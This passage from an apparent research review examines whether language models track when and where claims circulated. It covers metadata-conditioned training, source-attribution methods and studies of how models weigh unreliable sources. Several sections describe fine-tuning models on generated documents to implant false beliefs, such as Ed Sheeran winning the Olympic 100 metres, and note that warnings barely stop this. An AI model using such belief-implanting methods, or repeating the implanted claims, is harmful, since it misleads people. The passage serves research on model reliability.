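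For the causal test, a researcher would take two claims on the same topic, say one from 2014 and one from 2019, and swap their values along the direction for the year. The researcher would then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the real replies to each claim. Suppose that, after the 2014 claim, the replies from 2014 are 2 bits more probable than those from 2019. If the swap makes them 1 bit less probable, while a swap along a random direction has little effect, the model is using something like the date. The same test works for forums.

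The researcher should choose the ridge penalty on one group of topics and run the swap on another. They should also check whether the swap changes answers unrelated to dates, since directions for years have also affected other numbers.

The simplest part is to ask the model directly in which of the ten years, and on which of the five forums, a claim was mostly circulating. Researchers should test this in several ways, since any single method may understate how well the model can answer. They can include a few worked examples in the prompt, or compare the probabilities of all 50 combinations of year and forum instead of accepting the first answer the model writes. They should then compare the probe with whichever of these methods performs best.

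| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No gain over the words on new topics, though the positive control works | Against a linear representation of provenance |
| The same gain in a model that never saw the claims | General knowledge of periods and communities |
| A larger gain in the model that saw the claims | The model retains the provenance of particular claims |
| The larger gain, and swaps change the replies as predicted | The model also uses it |
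| Good answers to the direct question but no gain from the activations | The model can report provenance, but the probe looked in the wrong place or in the wrong way |

The third row is the minimum result needed to conclude that a model represents both when and where a claim was circulating. A gain for years but not for forums would support only the "when" part. That outcome is probably more likely, because researchers have found much more about dates than about sources.

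A search of arXiv found no laboratory that had published such a test on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) in 2026. The search didn't cover the laboratories' own websites, so one may exist. Outside researchers can't run most of the test on closed models because they can't see the activations, and Tayebi Arasteh left such models untested for a similar reason. They could still ask closed models the direct question. The rest would be easiest to try first on an open model with public training data, where researchers can also count the documents behind each claim.

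## Training models with labels for source and date

A language model usually has to infer from the text alone who is writing and when. In metadata conditioning, researchers supply this information by putting a label, such as a year or a web address, next to each training document. A model trained this way responds to source and date when the label is present. It's less clear whether the training also helps the model infer the source and date of an unlabeled claim, and one set of experiments suggests that it can make this harder.

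### A year in front of each sentence

An early version of the method comes from Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. Undated training text contains both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers", and a model that reads both can end up with low confidence in either. So they put a prefix such as "year: 2014" in front of each training sentence. The model then learned

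P(missing words | sentence, year)

They started from T5, an older Google model that learns by filling in blanks, and trained it further on news articles from 2010 to 2018, each labeled with its year, with equal numbers from each year. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same articles without the labels, and nine more models on articles from a single year each. They tested all the models on news and on statements about facts that change, such as which office a politician holds. The scores are F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

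| Training | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No year | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year in front | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Training with the year raised every score, but only by 1.5 to 2.4 points, and in the smallest version of T5 it didn't help with changing facts. When asked who led the British government in 2011, the model trained without years answered Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the model trained with years correctly answered David Cameron. No model predicted changes that came after 2018. The model trained with years did better on questions about 2019 and 2020 because it was more likely to keep giving answers that were still correct.

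Labels also reduced the training needed to update the model. When Dhingra and colleagues added articles from 2019, the labelled model needed only 10,000 further training steps to match a model retrained for 300,000, with little loss of older facts. Fan and colleagues describe a 2025 successor to the approach of training one model per year. It trains separate expert networks on different periods and sends each question to experts according to the question's date.

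Only about 4 percent of the news sentences mention a year between 2010 and 2018, so for nearly all the others the label supplied a date that the wording didn't state. But the label's meaning depends on the type of text. On a news article it is the publication date, which is a date when the claim was circulating. The models also trained on a small number of statements about changing facts, where the label is a year in which the statement was true. A false claim has a circulation date but no year in which it was true, so a model trained on both kinds of label might handle it badly.

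### A web address in front of each page

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled documents by outlet instead. Their method, MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), works in three steps:

1. For the first 90 percent of pretraining, put the web domain in front of each document, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. Compute the loss only on the document, so that the model learns to use the address but gets no practice at predicting it.
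3. For the last 10 percent, train on documents without addresses.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. Ordinary training reached 55.7 percent on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less data. The last step, training without addresses, was essential because a model that had addresses throughout evidently came to depend on them. It averaged only 50.3 percent when tested without them, and on one test of common sense it scored 37.2 percent instead of 64.8.

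The gain was smaller at the other sizes, at 0.2 points for 600 million parameters and 0.6 for both 3 and 8 billion. Gao and colleagues trained each model once. They estimated the noise by repeating the last tenth of ordinary training on different data, which changed the average by about 0.1 points. Full training runs would probably differ more. The labels also didn't reliably make the models more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the test built around misconceptions, the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, but scores fell slightly at the three other sizes.

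Surprisingly, the average was again 56.7 percent when each address was replaced with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". Labels that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", did worse, at 56.2 percent. Labels that show which documents belong together apparently help the model even when the labels are meaningless.

### Steering with real and invented addresses

A user can also put a web address in front of a question. Gao and colleagues tried this on four tests, using either factmonster.com, a trivia site, or boards.4chan.org. On common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7 percent with no address, 60.9 with the trivia site and 53.6 with 4chan. On the other three tests, the trivia site raised the score by 1.1 to 4.0 points and 4chan lowered it by 0.6 to 2.9. Each test had at most 1,000 questions, so the smaller changes could be chance, although they all went in the expected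 direction.

Invented addresses helped less. Gao and colleagues made up one to suit each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, and didn't try alternatives. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 percent, while the ordinary model's rose from 55.7 to 55.8. The paper's introduction attributes the 6-point gain to an invented address, but its results attribute it to the real trivia site's address. When the models wrote freely, starting with en.wikipedia.org made both models' text less toxic, with a larger reduction for MeCo.

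So the model has learned what kind of text each address tends to precede. A test of provenance needs the reverse, the likely address given the text, but Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(label | claim) ∝ P(claim | label) × P(label)

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ after a 4chan label and 2⁻⁴⁴ after a Wikipedia label, and the two labels are equally common. Given the claim, the 4chan label is then 16 times as likely as the Wikipedia label, which means a probability of 94 percent if the source is one of the two. The 2017 study of Reddit described earlier identified a comment's forum in much the same way. With labels for both forum and year, the method could estimate how likely a claim is to have come from each forum in each year.

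Using random strings as labels would make such a test more informative. A model could associate "4chan" with conspiracy theories because newspapers do, but no newspaper mentions "7dsjuj3a-olp0". If the model assigned QAnon's claims a higher probability after that string, it must have learned the connection from pages that carried the label.

### Which labels help

Other researchers have only partly reproduced these gains. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared three labels: the full web address, a rounded score for educational quality, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format. They left a random tenth of the documents unlabelled throughout training, instead of saving the unlabelled text for the end.

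Only the address sped up training. With it, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. The average score over nine tests was then 47.8 percent, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Adding either of the other labels to the address cancelled the benefit. MeCo did no better than ordinary training in this comparison, perhaps because the data and the test software were different.

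Topic and format labels were still useful for steering. To strengthen a label's effect, the researchers ran the model with and without it and exaggerated the difference in the scores it gave each possible next token:

guided score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 1 this is the same as adding the label to the prompt. They mostly used 1.5.

Later the same year, Fan and colleagues found in *Beyond URLs* that the other labels had failed because they were too coarse. The rounded quality score had only three values in this data. A score with two digits sped up training as much as the URL did, and free-form descriptions of topic and format saved about 20 percent of the tokens. If the benefit comes from detail, a label for one forum in one month might work better than the name of the whole site.

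However, the full address contains more than the source. The domain alone gave an average of 47.2 percent, the part after the domain gave 46.9, and the full address gave 47.7. The part after the domain often summarises the page, so the model can copy words from it. This part can also contain the publication date, so a model trained on full addresses may have received unintended date labels.

### Why a label can weaken inference

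None of these gains shows that a model has become better at recognising the source of unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial languages, where the correct label is always known. Five two-way choices determined the grammar of each text, giving 32 possible grammars. The researchers trained small models on these texts, leaving half of them unlabelled and labelling the other half with none, one, three or all five of the choices.

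They then used linear probes to recover the choices from the models' activations on unlabelled text. After only five tokens, the probes did notably worse on models trained with labels than on models trained without them, and their accuracy was close to chance when there were three or five labels. This gap had largely closed after 50 to 100 tokens.

The models' own writing followed a similar pattern. The table gives the share of texts that were grammatical after the model completed an opening of a given length:

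| Choices labelled in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Labelling some of the five choices helped a little when the openings were long, but labelling all five never clearly helped. When the openings were short, labelling three or more made the results much worse.

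Higuchi and colleagues explain the trade-off with essentially the same sum that showed why guessing the writer helps a model predict text. Without labels, the model has to learn both how each source continues a text and how likely each source is, given the text so far. A label identifies the source, so on labelled documents the model gets more practice at the first task and none at the second.

In a made-up example, users of r/conspiracy follow a certain phrase with "hoax" 40 percent of the time, and users of r/AskReddit 5 percent of the time. If a text is equally likely to come from either forum, the best prediction for "hoax" is 22.5 percent. If an earlier word makes r/conspiracy 90 percent likely, the best prediction rises to 36.5 percent, so a model predicts better if it uses that word to infer the forum. If a label names the forum, the best prediction is 40 or 5 percent whatever the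 earlier word was, so training doesn't reward the model for making that inference.

One of the study's measurements is hard to reconcile with this account. On unlabelled text, all the models predicted the next token about equally well, with losses that differed by no more than 0.0005 at the five positions measured. A model that couldn't infer the grammar from five tokens should have made worse predictions there. Perhaps the grammar matters little for predicting the next token at that point, and small errors accumulate when the model writes the rest of the text.

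The probes in *Beyond URLs* seem to show the opposite. They identified a *Guardian* article's writer, and a web page's quality and topic, more accurately from models trained with labels than from a model with ordinary training. The web address was among the best labels for both writers and quality. But these probes used the activation at the hundredth token, or at the last token in shorter documents, and by that length the artificial-language models trained with labels had mostly caught up with those trained without them. Both results could be right if labelled training helps a model recognise the source of a long post but hurts when the model sees only a sentence.

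This is a concern for provenance because a claim is usually one sentence. The lengths aren't directly comparable, though, since five English words can reveal much more than five symbols of an artificial language. MeCo's final training stage, which uses no labels, might also restore some of the lost ability. A researcher could test this by running the same source probe on single claims just before and after that stage.

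### Putting the label last

A label placed after the document has a different effect, because the model can learn to predict it from the text. In *Beyond URLs*, free-form topic descriptions placed there reduced the training tokens needed by about 20 percent, while web addresses barely helped. Models can also learn to predict dates. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier model whose pretraining tasks included predicting a document's timestamp.

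In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model name the exact document behind its answer, whereas data attribution looks for that document from outside the model. They generated 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about several invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents. Then they fine-tuned it to answer questions about half the documents and cite their identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

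Putting an identifier at the start or end of each document led to poor citations. With the identifier at the end, the model was trained to predict it from the whole document, but a question concerns only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, and for 47.3 percent of those answers its first citation was the right document. Questions about different people with the same surname led to almost completely different lists of citations, which suggests that the model wasn't simply guessing from the surname.

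Repetition increased the amount of training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. An alternative was to put the identifier only at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. This gave reasonable citations and damaged the model less, but made its answers longer.

Both methods also relied on extra copies of each document with the sentences shuffled. Repeating a fact in other documents improved the answers but not the citations. This suggests that seeing a claim often isn't enough for a model to learn where it came from. The model may also need to see the same source attached to the claim in different contexts.

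### Citing real documents

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took on the harder case of real text, using Wikipedia, scientific papers and ordinary web pages, along with a set of invented documents. Each document was identified by its title. The paper compared two ways to continue pretraining Qwen2.5 7B. "Passive indexing" puts the title after each chunk of text. "Active indexing" adds practice questions written by other language models. Some are about the contents of a named document, and others require an answer that combines several documents and cites each one. These questions amounted to seven times as much text as the documents.

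After fine-tuning on how to cite, the models could choose only from the real titles. The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct:

| Documents | Fine-tuning only | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Active indexing helped everywhere, but more than two thirds of the citations were still wrong. For papers and invented documents, the scoring accepted only one document per question, so it may have rejected some valid citations. The high starting score for Wikipedia is probably misleading, because Wikipedia titles are mostly names that already appear in the question or answer.

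Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, which got 23.0 percent of its Wikipedia citations right and none of those for papers or web pages. The web page result means little because a language model had made up titles for pages that lacked good ones, and GPT-4.1 couldn't have known those titles. The result for papers is more informative, although GPT-4.1 had to produce titles without a list to choose from.

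After many passes of passive indexing, a model trained on the invented documents alone could name the title 74.6 percent of the time when given a full document, but only 6.0 percent of the time when given a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2 and 54.2 percent. So a model can store the link between a text and its label and still fail to use it for a single fact from that text. A probe that identifies the source of whole forum posts could fail on individual claims for the same reason.

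Models trained with active indexing could get some citations right by guessing titles that resemble the answer. Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by their similarity to each question and answer, and the correct title came 208th on average. Citations were right 55.9 percent of the time when the correct title ranked near the top and 40.0 percent when it ranked lowest, so guessing helps but can't account for most of the correct citations.

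These methods would need changes before they could represent a claim's provenance. Each fact in Khalifa and colleagues' data appears in exactly one document, while a widespread rumour has thousands of sources. Labels for forum and year would suit rumours better than titles, because many documents can share one label and the model could spread its probability over several. Such training could also provide the positive control for the direct test proposed earlier. (Whether a model also learns which sources are reliable is a separate question.)

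### From the prompt or from training

A claim's source in the training data matters only if the model's answer depends on its training. If a user pastes in a forum post and asks about its contents, the model can answer from the prompt. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish answers based on the prompt from answers based on training, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

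They took passages from Wikipedia and checked whether the model could supply a name from each passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name, so the model had to complete a sentence from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to copy it. Linear probes on the activations at the last token of the name distinguished the two cases with an F1 of 0.94 to 0.96 (out of 1). Classifiers that saw only the passage reached 0.65 to 0.68, so here the activations distinguished the cases much better than the wording did. The probes also worked on two other sets of questions without retraining.

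The probes did worse when Boer and colleagues placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a small neural network's fell to 0.54, close to chance. The neural network, which is more flexible, had apparently learned to check whether the answer appeared in the prompt. Even the linear probe has only two categories, so it would label both a rumour learned from /pol/ and a fact learned from an encyclopedia as memory.

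When the model knew the answer but relied on an irrelevant passage, its error rate rose by up to about 70 percent. When it relied on memory although the answer was in the passage, the error rate rose by about 30 percent. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source.

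## Whether models learn to discount unreliable sources

A model could retain the fact that a claim came from 4chan and still answer as if the claim were true. Information about sources can improve answers only if the model learns less from unreliable sources or relies less on what it learned from them. When researchers say a model "believes" a claim, they usually mean only that it answers questions as if the claim were true.

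Gao and colleagues found that putting 4chan's web address in the prompt slightly lowered a model's test scores. This doesn't show whether the model discounted 4chan's pages during training. It may have learned just as much from them as from any others.

### Random tags as sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn that a source is unreliable and then learn less from it (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*). As in the later study of training order, they replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings. They also wrote "definitions" such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source and the rest means that xyz is Cleopatra.

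1. In the first stage, they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the renamed people. For 1,000 people, the definitions had one tag and always agreed with the answers. For another 1,000, they had a different tag and always disagreed. For example, a definition might say that abc is Socrates when the answers put abc in the UK.
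2. In the second stage, they trained the model only on definitions of new people, 320 with each tag.

They then asked questions about the new people. The model's answers fitted a person's definition more often when that definition had the reliable tag. Both tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from the first stage. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but used the unreliable ones less when answering questions.

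Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant". The effect became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It disappeared when each tag was right only half the time. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one.

One result complicates the story. When asked directly for the name behind a random string, the model did better on people whose definitions had a completely new tag than on people with the reliable tag. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can discount a bad source than that it gives extra weight to a good one. (When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag came out ahead of the new one.)

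Their main explanation concerns gradients. Training on a definition changes the model's weights a little, which also changes its loss on a related question:

change in loss on the question ≈ −η × ∇L(question) · ∇L(definition)

Here η is the size of the training step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and learning the definition makes the right answer more likely, but if they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition without changing its answers. After the first stage, the gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, even for people the model had not yet trained on. The reason is less clear, but the researchers suspect that it is because training in small batches is known to favour aligned gradients. The effect did fade with larger batches, but the model's performance on everything else also got worse.

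They also trained a linear probe to recover a definition's tag from the model's activations while it processed a question about the person. With the usual word order, the probe did no better than guessing. So a source can affect how much a model learns from a claim even if a linear probe can't find that source in the model's activations.

### Credible people and institutions

The tags were artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest trying real training data next. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer to that in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents about a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Afterwards the model generally answered as if the claim were true, used it in related tasks and defended it in arguments.

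To test the effect of credibility, the researchers rewrote the documents. One version attributed the false claims to well-known people and institutions, another to plausible invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The model believed the claims to about the same degree in all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

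This is evidence against a strong effect of reputation in ordinary prose. But Slocum and colleagues compared credible sources with unknown ones. They didn't include a source with a bad record, such as 4chan, and the effect in the experiment with tags was clearest for that kind of source.

### Grouping writers by truthfulness

A model can't learn the reliability of every writer separately, because most of them appear only once or twice in its training text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that it learns about groups instead. On their "persona hypothesis", writers who tend to be truthful also share other features, such as a formal style. A model can then infer from a text which group its writer belongs to:

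P(next claim is true) = Σ over groups of P(true | group) × P(group | text so far)

Suppose writers fall into two equally large groups, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. If a writer has been right about three unrelated subjects, the chance that they belong to the first group is 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³), or 99.9 percent. Their chance of being right about a fourth subject is then about 90 percent. If being right about one subject had no connection with being right about another, the writer's record on the first three would not help predict whether they were right about the fourth.

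Joshi and colleagues first tested this on Alpaca, an early chat model, using TruthfulQA, the test built around misconceptions. Using only the model's activations for the question, a linear probe could predict whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 of about 65 percent, modestly better than guessing. Many questions in TruthfulQA contain a false assumption, and the probe may have detected that.

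They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others, which covered unrelated facts. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, as judged by people:

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA | Another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| General trivia | 15.2 | 45.3 |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model anything about climate, so the change on TruthfulQA probably reflects a general shift towards truthful answers. But part of the change could come from a habit of answering "no", which is often correct on this test. The second set has only 83 questions, so its margin of error is about 10 points. The 5-point gain after training on true answers is within that margin, but the drop after training on false answers is too large to be chance.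 The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that untruthfulness spreads between topics than that truthfulness does.

The third experiment used arithmetic, which let the researchers control who was truthful. They invented operators that each had a true and a false meaning. For instance, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false meaning (subtraction). Simulated writers produced equations, each beginning with the writer's name. Truthful writers used the true meaning of every operator at least 80 percent of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20 percent.

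If a writer had been truthful about three operators, a small network trained on these equations favoured the true answer for a fourth that it had never seen that writer use. The network no longer generalised in this way when Joshi and colleagues changed the data so that each fully observed writer was right about a different pair of operators. It even favoured the false answer for the most truthful new writer, because the most similar writer in its training data was wrong about that operator.

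Probes also recovered both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whichever kind of writer the equation came from. Accuracy was 92 to 100 percent for the true answer and 79 to 96 percent for the false one, compared with less than 50 percent for the answer to an unrelated operation. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected one to fit the writer. A language model that worked this way would not need to reject QAnon's claims during training. It could learn both the claims and the denials, and produce whichever fitted the kind of writer it was imitating.

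The main weakness of the arithmetic experiment is that every equation came with the writer's name, whereas a language model usually has to infer who wrote a text. Both this study and the one on tags are early results from small models and artificial data. Later work on viewpoints fits the persona hypothesis fairly well, especially Graham and colleagues' finding that accurate answers in a wellness magazine's voice made GPT-4.1 more credulous. But that work concerns how models answer, and it gives little reason to think that they learn less from untruthful writers.

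### Warnings that models fail to learn from

Slocum and colleagues tested what should be the easiest unreliable source to discount, a document that states that its contents are false. They began every training document with a one-sentence warning that it was artificial and meant to give language models a false belief, and also tried a longer warning that listed the false parts. Both warnings reduced belief in blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When asked about such a document directly, the models easily recognised that it was unreliable.

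Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) studied this more thoroughly in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document to explain that the story was invented. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on the documents for each claim. Belief is the share of answers to 50 questions per claim that treated the claim as true:

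| What the model received | Belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than 4 points when the model was trained on the documents, although the same model mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its context. Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim barely helped. The effect also occurred in GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. In a smaller Qwen model, training on documents that labelled the claim as fiction or gave it a 3 percent chance of being true also raised belief, from 12 percent to over 97 percent.

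Two changes did reduce belief. When the documents also gave the correct version, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, belief fell to 39.9 percent. When the denial was part of the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief fell to 0 percent for one claim and to 7 percent for another, that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied this when asked open questions but still tended to fill a gap in a sentence with "dentist", probably because it had read the name and the word together so often. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, belief in this claim fell to 1.6 percent.

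The wording of a debunking article could therefore matter a lot for claims like QAnon's. "Clinton was not arrested" should teach a model that the claim is false, while a copy of Q's first post under a banner marked "false" might teach it that the claim is true. In the invented example of 1,000 documents about QAnon, more than half were news and debunking, but the number of documents that reject a claim doesn't show how far they counteract it.

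Mayne and colleagues explain the effect as a bias in training towards solutions in which the model treats the claim as true. To test this, they trained a model on documents with repeated warnings while also training it to deny the claim in conversation. The model learned to deny the claim and still predicted new documents of this kind as well as a model that believed it, with a loss of 1.12 for both. When they removed the conversations and continued training on the documents, belief quickly returned. A model can therefore learn the documents without believing the claim, but training on them alone tends to produce belief. The researchers leave open where the bias comes from.

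Belief may depend partly on whether the model needs to store the claim in its weights. In another short experiment, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model to predict only the document that followed. This prevented belief entirely, presumably because the model could copy the claim from the message. Copying may also explain another result from Slocum and colleagues, who prevented belief by placing a summary of the false facts in the prompt during training, with an instruction to pretend that they were true. They attribute this to the pretence, but the summary alone might have been enough.

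### Sources in the prompt

The low figure of 15.3 percent for documents in the prompt suggests that models are better at judging text in a prompt than text they were trained on. Models also hold false beliefs from a prompt less firmly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method for training a model to treat facts listed in its prompt as true. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but the model gave them up more easily under repeated challenge than beliefs from training on documents.

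Judging sources in a prompt is still far from a solved problem. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitated the style of a source and came with its web address. The reliable sources were Encyclopedia Britannica, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The others were Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and rambling, conspiratorial manifestos with no known author. The prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents, and had three versions:

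- The only relevant document is unreliable, so the model should say that it doesn't know the answer.
- A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, so the model should give the reliable one.
- The model has to write a summary from two documents without using anything from the unreliable one.

The table gives error rates in percent when the unreliable document was from 4chan and the reliable one, if any, was from Britannica:

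| Model | Only 4chan | Conflicting figures | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |

The last three models in the table, which reason before answering, nearly always chose Britannica's figure, so they can evidently take the source into account. But when it had no other source, o3 repeated 4chan's figure almost every time, and it did the same with fan fiction and the manifestos. Fan fiction misled most models more than 4chan did. When fan fiction's figure conflicted with Britannica's, GPT-4o was wrong 24.3 percent of the time. Reddit had the most influence on summaries. When the other document was from Britannica, the last four models in the table had error rates of 57 to 68 percent.

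All the models could correctly say which sources were better when asked, but they don't act on that judgement. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that a fan fiction story was not a factual source. Its final text still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a conflicting detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini's error rate rose to 24.0 percent, but the test counts "I don't know" as an error, and Gemini gave that answer 22 percent of the time. It apparently gave the unreliable site's version in only about 2 percent of cases.

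A model's preference for good sources can also be fragile. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person or thing, and measured

preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A without sources)

All 13 models preferred tables with a named source to tables without one. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model switched to it, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The effect was about the same (34 points) when the two tables came from different users, but naming both users above a single table shifted the preference by only 6 points. The repeated text therefore mattered more than the number of people who agreed. Instructing the models to ignore repetition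 helped but usually wasn't enough. Fine-tuning a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without repetition, and instructing it to consider credibility, removed almost four fifths of the effect.

Both tests used models from 2024 and 2025. A brief search found no comparable scores for models released in 2026. Those models may well do better, given how much reasoning helped on conflicting figures.

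### Why the results differ

The studies of training agree more than their conclusions suggest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model learns somewhat less from a source with a bad record, and Mayne and colleagues found that it learns slightly less from a document with a warning (88.6 percent, against 92.4 percent without one). Neither study found that a model rejects what an unreliable source says.

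Training on many documents may also hide a discount. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in a false fact usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and was already high by 10,000 for more plausible facts. If a model learned only half as much from each unreliable document, 40,000 of them would still have the effect of 20,000 reliable ones, and belief would look almost unchanged. A test with a few thousand documents would be more sensitive, and also more realistic for an obscure rumour.

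The two experiments also differed in what training rewarded. In the experiment with tags, the model first had to answer questions for which one source was helpful and the other misleading, so using the tag improved its predictions. In *Negation Neglect*, a model could predict the rest of the document equally well whether or not it believed the claim that the warnings called false. Training a model first on many claims with warnings, along with text that treats those claims as false, might teach it what the warnings mean. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this, with mixed or negative results, so the difference in rewards may not fully explain the difference in outcomes.

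The persona experiments mostly test which answer a model selects when its training text contained both a common misconception and the truth. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about Ed Sheeran's gold medal supplies only the false claim, which may be why adding the correct winner more than halved the rate of belief. Ordinary pretraining text contains both sides of many disputes, mixed in with everything else, so it may do more to train a model to track who says what. None of these studies tested pretraining on real text.

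## Whether date and source information makes answers more truthful

How much a claim's source should affect belief depends on how many people had separate reasons for making it. A thousand posts are strong evidence if each person saw the event for themselves, but hardly better than a single post if they are all copies of it.

### Adding up reports

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Independent reports multiply the odds, so on a logarithmic scale their effects add up:

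log-odds after = log-odds before + Σ log [P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)]

The fraction in brackets is the report's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1.1 means that people are 10 percent more likely to post the claim if it is true than if it is false, which is weak evidence. One such post adds ln 1.1, or about 0.1, to the natural log-odds. If 1,000 of these posts are counted as independent evidence, they add about 95, which multiplies the odds by roughly 10⁴¹ and makes almost any claim look certain. But if they are all copies of one original, the correct total is still about 0.1, which raises a claim's chance of being true from 0.10 percent to only 0.11 percent.

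A copy adds nothing because

P(original and copy | true) = P(original | true) × P(copy | original, true)

If people share a post without checking it, the last term is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

Most posts on a forum are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for reports whose errors are normally distributed and equally correlated. If the correlation is ρ, k reports are worth

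k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

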